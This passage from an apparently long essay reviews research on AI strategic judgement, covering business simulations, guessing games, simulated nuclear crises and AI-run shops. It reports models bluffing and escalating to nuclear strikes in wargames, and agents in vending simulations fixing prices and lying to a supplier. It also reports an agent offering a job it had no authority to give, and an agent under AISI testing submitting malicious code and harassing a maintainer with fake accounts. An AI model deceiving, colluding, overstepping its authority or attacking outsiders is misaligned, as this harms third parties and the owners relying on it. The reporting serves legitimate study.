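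Around the fourth year, foreign competitors force down the price of the established battery. The new battery needs several years of research before many customers want it, but then its sales can grow very quickly. Players must spend enough on it to replace the old business, but they run out of money if they spend too much too early. The simulation dismisses players who make repeated losses or very poor sales forecasts.

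Most of the models already had information about how to win Back Bay Battery. When Allen and McDonald asked six of them about the game, four gave detailed descriptions that matched published teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its markets, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give useful advice about the disguised version.

Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student. Several models from early 2025, including o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did better than the average student. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later that year, scored below the student average.

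The later models typically made good profits from the established battery but invested too little in the new one. GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on it because the work would take so long to pay off. The pattern was similar in an easier version of the simulation, where players could not be dismissed.

These models were better than their predecessors at science questions, so progress on verifiable tasks did not carry over to this simulation. That is some support for the present-methods version of the claim. But the result depends partly on how Allen and McDonald combined three measures:

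score = (total profit + total sales + final-year sales of the new battery) / 3

The researchers scaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, and they left the new battery's final-year sales out of total sales. For example, a cautious player might score 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for sales and 0 for the new battery, while a bolder player scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the bolder player wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the owners needed cash and gave profit 80% of the weight and the other measures 10% each, the cautious player would win by 0.75 to 0.67. Nobody had told the models or the students which measure mattered most, so they also had to guess the goal.

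The simulation is also meant to teach that neglecting new technology is dangerous for successful companies. The students were taking a course on that subject, so they had reason to expect the new battery to succeed. Many real technologies never succeed, so caution like GPT-5's would sometimes be right.

A different goal doesn't fully explain the poor results, though. When Allen and McDonald told the models to concentrate on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still did worse than o3-mini did without the hint. With the hint, o3-mini overspent on the new battery, lost the profits that paid for the research, and was out of a job much earlier. A good manager would follow the instruction while protecting those profits.

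### Gambling with cards and coins

Psychologists use simpler tasks to study choices under risk and uncertainty. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three of these tasks to 360 people and five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the first, players repeatedly choose a card from one of four decks. Two decks give larger immediate rewards but lose money in the long run because of occasional large penalties. All five models did better than the people, and four came close to the best known strategies.

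The models learned differently from people, making more use of the whole record of wins and losses and more consistently picking the deck that looked best. By the end, people split their choices about equally between the two good decks, which were worth the same on average, whereas each model favoured one of them. Consistency helps when the decks stay the same, for the same reason that formulas beat noisy experts. It could be a handicap if the decks changed, but most of the models also beat people at a card-sorting task that tests how well players adapt to changing conditions.

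People and models differed in a more worrying way on a coin-finding task. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet little when the colours split six to four, and much more when they split nine to one. The two highest-scoring models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of what they could, whatever the odds.

Large bets maximise the average result but can be disastrous for anyone who gets only one outcome. Suppose a company stakes 90% of its capital on a venture that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. On average the company gains 18% of its capital (0.6 × 90% − 0.4 × 90%), but it has a 40% chance of being left with only a tenth of what it had. A high score in the laboratory would therefore be a poor reason to let a model that bets this way decide how much a company invests.

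### Guessing what other people will guess

In most strategic decisions, the result also depends on what others do. Economists study this with a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be about 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be 22, and if everyone reasoned one step further, it would be 15. Perfectly rational players who expected each other to be the same would continue this reasoning and choose 0.

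Real people usually stop after a step or two. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students chose 36.73 on average. Suppose a new player joins 17 students like these and guesses g. The winning number is then

⅔ × (17 × 36.73 + g) / 18

A player who chooses the theoretical answer of 0 misses the winning number, 23.1, by a wide margin. The best guess is 24.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked each of five models 50 times to play against opponents described as undergraduates. The models did not play against live people, but the formula shows how the average guesses of four of them would have done against Nagel's students.

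| Player | Average guess | Winning number | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 23.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.7 | 8.8 |
| Average student | 36.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 23.2 | 20.4 |

Llama's answer was closest to the theoretical one but would have done worst, because it relied on the students reasoning as far as Llama did. GPT-4o's answer would have been nearly right, though in a real game one of the 17 students might well have been closer. The instructions also described each model's opponents as having the same skills and knowledge as the model, which may have led some models to overestimate the students.

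A company that relies on an AI adviser could make Llama's mistake when cutting prices. The adviser might calculate that a rival would lose money by matching the cut and should therefore leave the market. If the rival is a family firm whose owners would rather lose money for ten years than give up their grandfather's business, the company will start a price war without driving the rival out.

The models could adjust to their opponents. GPT-4o's average guess was 30.4 against people with low scores on a test of careful thinking and 8.6 against people with high scores. People can misjudge machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people, apparently because they expected the models to be more rational, although both models, which were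 early versions, had picked 50.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so neither player needs to guess what the other will do. If the guesses are 20 and 50, two-thirds of the average is 23.3, and 20 is closer. A player who chooses 0 therefore cannot lose. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that none of the models' explanations correctly identified this. The models kept estimating what the opponent would choose, and against first-year students their average guesses ranged from 19 to 26.

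Commonsense judgement includes noticing when the usual reasoning doesn't apply, and this is a small example of failing to do so. But many people failed in the same way. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of people at conferences on economics and the psychology of decision-making chose 0. The result is evidence that these models lacked this part of judgement, but little evidence that people have it more reliably.

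### Opponents with habits

Repeated games test whether a player can learn how a particular opponent behaves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program was built to repeat its move after a loss, so anyone who beat it could in principle keep winning with the same move. People finished about six wins ahead of this program on average, while the models finished about six behind. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 behind. The models did better than people against another program, which changed its move after losing.

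Newer models have done better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against programs that followed fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. In a 2024 study of a similar but much shorter game, GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

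To find out why, Wang and colleagues used software to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The simple program that best predicted people's moves counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move tended to follow which. If an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order, tracking the sequence can predict every move, while counting doesn't help because each move comes up a third of the time. These programs describe behaviour and may not match what goes on inside a person or a model, but they suggest that the models won by using more of the pattern in their opponents' moves.

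Both the models and the people did worse against computer opponents that learned from their moves. None of the programs that Wang and colleagues found to describe the players' strategies accounted for an opponent who was also trying to predict the player's next move. Business rivals routinely try to predict each other's moves, so the models' lead over people against opponents with fixed strategies may not carry over to a price war.

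A good strategy can also mean coordinating with a rival instead of beating it. Two carmakers may each prefer their own design of charging plug, but both will lose customers if they can't agree on one. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, compiled fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games. The models, most of them now old, were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people, but did worse in a game that required coordination. Teo worked largely from the studies' abstracts, so these findings are only a rough guide.

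Laboratory games favour machines because their designers have already done the hardest parts of a strategic decision. The instructions list the possible moves and the value of each outcome, so the player doesn't need to look for options or estimate payoffs. In a repeated game, the player finds out at once whether a move worked, and a pattern that appears in round 50 usually still holds in round 300. Teo adds that textbooks contain the solutions to many of these games, so a model may only need to recall the answer.

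Csaszar and colleagues make a similar objection to business simulations, which measure performance against payoffs fixed by the designers. A real company facing a cheaper rival has no fixed list of options or payoffs. It can cut its prices, buy the rival, sign up the rival's best supplier or start selling something else, and the rival may do something that neither company has thought of.

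## Nuclear crises, real and simulated

Nuclear crises are an extreme case of strategic decision-making, because there have been very few of them and nobody can experiment with a real one. People who want humans to stay in charge often cite two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov. Researchers study how machines would behave by putting language models in simulated crises.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

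On 26 September 1983 Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko reported one launch from the United States, followed by four more. Procedure called for Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

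Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a first strike, not five. Oko was new, and he didn't trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles would not yet have been in its range. He also said he had never been certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty.

The small number of missiles was good evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows:

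odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of this alarm in an attack / chance of it otherwise)

Suppose the odds of an attack on any one night were 1 to 100,000, and Oko gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. If an attack was certain to set off an alarm, the odds after an alarm would be 1 to 100. Suppose also that only one attack in 20 would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. The odds of an attack would then be 1 to 1,000. A program could do the same calculation, but only if someone had thought to include how an attack would probably begin.

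People still dispute how close the incident came to causing a war. Petrov controlled no missiles, and Russian officials have since said that a warning from one system could not have triggered a launch. But Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that autumn, and if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, they would have had only minutes to decide.

Arkhipov's case dates from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and only Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused.

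The evidence for a formal vote is weak. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that Savitsky had angrily ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired near it. Veterans also disagree about whether the captain needed an order from Moscow to fire. Arkhipov knew no more about events outside than Savitsky did, so he seems to have contributed calm and authority.

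### When people misread the machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter, and some of them told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The US Navy's investigators concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

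Petrov was right to distrust his warning system, but the crew of the *Vincennes* should have paid closer attention to what their ship's computers showed. Goldfarb and Lindsay's warship example assumes that a commander weighs losing the ship against shooting down an airliner, but the captain of the *Vincennes* was relying on wrong facts from his crew.

Counting only the cases in which people averted disaster makes human judgement look more reliable than it is. To decide whether people should be able to override warning systems, one would need to know how often they wrongly dismiss real warnings as well as how often they rightly dismiss false ones. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so a Soviet officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time. Petrov had good reasons for his decision, but one can't tell good judgement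 from that simple rule by the outcome alone.

The B-59 incident is also evidence against human judgement. If the popular version is true, Arkhipov prevented a disaster that two other experienced officers were about to cause by firing the torpedo. A different officer in his place might have agreed with them, which is the kind of variation that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise.

### Payne's simulated crises

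In *AI Arms and Influence*, the best-known test of current methods, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

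On each turn, a model assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been, and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to the nuclear destruction of cities. A side won by gaining enough territory, or by holding more than its opponent when time ran out.

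Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Around the level of nuclear threats, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 was honest and restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer whose threats could be ignored.

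Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, and it won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would keep avoiding nuclear weapons because it feared Gemini's larger arsenal. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast nothing worse than a threat. Gemini had identified the fact that should have changed its forecast but failed to use it, much like the first robot in Dennett's story.

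One scenario was similar to Petrov's situation. The models received intelligence that the enemy was about to launch, and were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In its game against Gemini, Claude held back at first, reasoning that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini played the same scenario against GPT-5.2 and ordered an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose one.

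No model surrendered or made even a symbolic concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were of this kind. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, including threats. For actual strikes, the paper reports 18% in one place and 14% in another.

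### What the 95% figure means

News reports and commentary often quote a figure of 95% from Payne's study but differ on what it measures, and the paper reports that figure for two different results. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target, in 95% of games (20 of 21). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of games, and at least one side did so in every game.

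The share of games that include a nuclear strike can make a fairly rare choice look routine. The average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, a 31-move game would have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11% of its moves.

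The critique's main objection is to a rule about accidents. Once a model reached the nuclear part of the scale, each of its moves had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made a move milder. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which in one game was strikes on military targets. Payne reports this, but the paper's totals include moves that accidents made worse, so models may have chosen to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 95% of games.

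### Other models and other games

Payne's results fit a pattern seen in earlier models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the experiment had eight countries, each run by a model, respond to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no crisis.

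All five models escalated at first, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. These models are now several generations old.

A larger test found much less nuclear use than Payne did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five options each, from no escalation to nuclear use. The scenarios had no opponent and no score. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

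Even a 2% chance of a nuclear strike per decision would be alarming in a long crisis, because over 31 independent decisions it would lead to at least one strike 47% of the time. The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser this inconsistent would be hard to rely on, however often it chose nuclear options on average.

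In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game. Each advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent with no nuclear weapons, and the instructions said its leaders expected to win. A nuclear launch would win the game at once, with no risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was already far ahead and would win without launching. When asked in English, GPT-5.2 launched anyway in all 30 runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

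Sonnet's launches fell to zero when Touchent asked in Japanese. In a further test, the question was in English but the instructions specified which language Sonnet should reason in. It launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instructions did not mention morality or civilians, but the Japanese reasoning often did.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

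| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question, no opponent or score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Game of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, and a launch wins at once | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows use different units and different kinds of strike, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the differences are large enough that any description of GPT-5.2 as peaceful or aggressive needs to specify the game it was playing.

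### Models or games

Payne thinks the models may lack a human sense of what is unthinkable. In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne writes that the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step in a conflict and showed little horror at the prospect of all-out war. Fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but a language model has no body to lose or children to worry about. This is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that judgement requires having something at stake.

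Payne also suggests another explanation, that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons could be weaker than it looks. No country has used one in war since 1945, but there have been few serious nuclear crises, and some may have ended well by luck.

The other reading is that the game's rules encouraged escalation. In Payne's simulation, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, which decided the winner. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack, and one included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A player who wanted to win had little reason to make a concession, so the absence of concessions by any model is weak evidence about what models would do when a concession could bring peace.

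League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found some support for this reading in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and present their explanation as a hypothesis. To test it, they propose varying the goals and the format of the moves separately, over a few hundred runs with a single model.

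The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the same reason to launch in Touchent's game, but one never launched when it was unnecessary and the other always did. Changing the language did not change the incentives either. In that version of the game, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its English reasoning used moral language, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The model had evidently learned moral objections to nuclear war, but its reasoning did not always include them when they mattered.

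*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing they would. Their private doubts rarely reach the internet. A model that learned from this text would have a distorted picture of how leaders decide. If this explanation is right, better training text might help, so the explanation doesn't support the claim that machines can never have judgement.

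Even if the rules explain most of the escalation, a model that pursues a stated goal regardless of everything else is still a poor adviser. Leaders often say they want to win, without listing everything they would refuse to do to achieve it. Commonsense judgement includes supplying those limits. On the other hand, people playing a game also try to win, and would find it odd if an opponent surrendered to save imaginary civilians.

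### Why the games need human players

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better. If experienced officials played the same game and used nuclear weapons in nine games out of ten, the 95% figure would mainly be a result of the game, whereas a rate of one in ten would be strong evidence that the models lacked a restraint that people have. The officials would need the same instructions, actions, deadlines and accident rule as the models.

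They would also need to play enough games. Suppose people used nuclear weapons in 15 of 21 games, compared with 20 of 21 for the models. If people and models were equally likely to use them, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Even a large control group would leave open how people would act in a real crisis, because people who know that a war is imaginary may take risks they would never take in a real one.

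For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 national security experts, who worked in 21 teams to play out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of experts playing the same crisis. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new automated weapon. In the second, they had to respond after the weapon had malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties.

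Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose eight about as often. The models were more willing than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 was more willing than GPT-4 to fire on Chinese ships. These results offer some support for the reliability version of the claim, but only for two models that are now very old.

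The models were also poor at simulating disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams chose, and Lamparth and colleagues described the discussions as having a "farcical harmony". A simulated crew of B-59 might never have included someone who dissented as Arkhipov did. In a real government, an adviser who simply agrees with everyone else removes one of the protections a group can offer.

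Lamparth and colleagues also cite early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models. The computers played more "rationally" but used nuclear weapons more. This suggests that human players do show some restraint. However, those programs worked nothing like language models.

Repeating such a comparison with current models would be practical. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could give the same briefings to language models and compare the models' choices with the players'.

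### Simulations as an aid to thinking

Many strategists see a more modest use for these models. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a war. They would rather have people make the decisions in the game and use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions.

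League and Dawson think games with AI players are worth studying too, since people and machines may make future decisions together. But they warn that models sometimes reproduce historical events instead of responding to the situation in the game. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A planner could run such a model a thousand times and get consistent results that wouldn't help with a new kind of crisis.

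Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated wars between the United States and China. Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose a regional war, not when its survival was in danger. Their use was usually limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay's exercises with human players pointed to a similar threshold for nuclear use. However, the model's agreement with the human players is not surprising, because Keay had given it military doctrine and lessons from earlier wargames.

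## AI agents acting over long tasks

Most of the models in the crisis games picked an action from a list when prompted to decide. An AI agent running a shop gets no such signal. It has to notice the one message among hundreds that should change its plans, and keep pursuing its goal while customers ask for favours.

Small mistakes also have time to build up. Suppose a job involves 200 decisions, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. People get through long projects in much the same way, by catching and fixing their mistakes.

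Memory is another difficulty. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the records of a business soon exceed that limit. An agent therefore keeps notes, and has to recognise when to look something up. Test questions avoid this problem because they include everything the model needs.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The companies told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

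Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent, Claudius, that ran a small shop and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. It also charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next door, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

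Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, any product priced less than a third above cost sells at a loss. For example, a snack that costs $3 and normally sells for $3.80 brings in only $2.85. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point. It later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

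Ignoring the $100 offer looks like a failure to see an opportunity. The discounts are harder to explain that way, because Claudius had accepted the objection to them. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly found that the agents running the company's vending machines handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. None made a meaningful profit, even with regular help.

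Later that year Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before promising either. So at least some of the early mistakes came from poor tools and habits that the developers could fix, which counts against the present-methods version of the claim.

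Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to make it stricter about money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Having a copy of the same model review decisions may reduce random errors, but it doesn't correct systematic ones.

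Some of the later mistakes are weak evidence of poor judgement. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law either. Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is stronger evidence. Claudius tried to hire the employee who reported the theft as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

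Claudius remained easy to fool. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run a version of the shop in their newsroom, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. A human shop assistant may be bad at setting prices but would be very unlikely to give away all the stock. This supports the reliability version of the claim, which depends on the worst mistakes as well as the average ones.

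### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500 and has to cope with late deliveries, demands for refunds and suppliers who try to exploit it. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly eight times Opus 4.6's average. That figure is not a person's actual score, and someone playing for the first time might do much worse. Allen and McDonald did have scores from MBA students for the battery simulation, and several models beat the average student.

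Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version of the vending simulation, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under false names. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, though a score against rivals isn't directly comparable with a solo one. The models began coordinating their prices when they learned they would be competing on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

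Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar conduct by Anthropic's Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Forming a cartel takes some understanding of how rivals will react, so the cartels are evidence of strategic skill. But price-fixing is illegal in the United States and many other countries, and an agent that tried it in a real market could cost its owner far more than it earned.

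Claudius and Fable 5 both weighed their goals badly. Claudius gave up profit to please its customers, while Fable 5 pursued profit by means that most owners would forbid. The models may also have treated the simulation as a game, and people also do things in games that they would never do at work.

### Real shops and cafés

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes how the office experiment led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for one of these, Andon Market in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. About $60,000 was left by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday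 afternoon.

Luna's handling of one employee shows how a long task differs from a test question. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. A test that gave a model the policy and the attendance record and asked what to do would have missed the problem, because Luna had trouble recognising that a decision was needed.

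Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back room, to avoid leaving the shop unattended. Like the importer's manager, the clerk overrode a decision because of something a person on the spot could see. The clerk also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

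Mona, the AI agent that ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had trouble with unstated requirements. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. As in the car wash test, these plans solved the obvious problem but overlooked what the solution was for.

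PBS reported in May 2026 that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. New cafés and shops often lose money under human managers too. There was no second shop in San Francisco with a human manager and the same $100,000 for comparison, so we can't tell much from the losses about whether a person would have done better.

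The stories of odd purchases are also selective. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* notes that Andon Labs set up the café to expose failures, and people remember an order for 120 eggs better than routine orders for milk. Some of the incidents are already dated. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it forgot the attendance policy, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows it using Claude Fable 5.2 by December.

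### Saying and doing

In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 failed far more seriously during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It submitted malicious code to a real public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions against outsiders during AISI's testing. The researchers had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off the usual safety filters and not told them to stay off the internet.

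In August AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought the project was part of an invented exercise, it misread its situation, which is a different failure from knowingly attacking a stranger. One way to tell these failures apart is to rerun the scenario and tell the agent plainly that the target is a real, unrelated person. If ignorance caused the attack, this should make another one less likely, unless the agent does not believe what it is told, which is possible because tests often include invented people.

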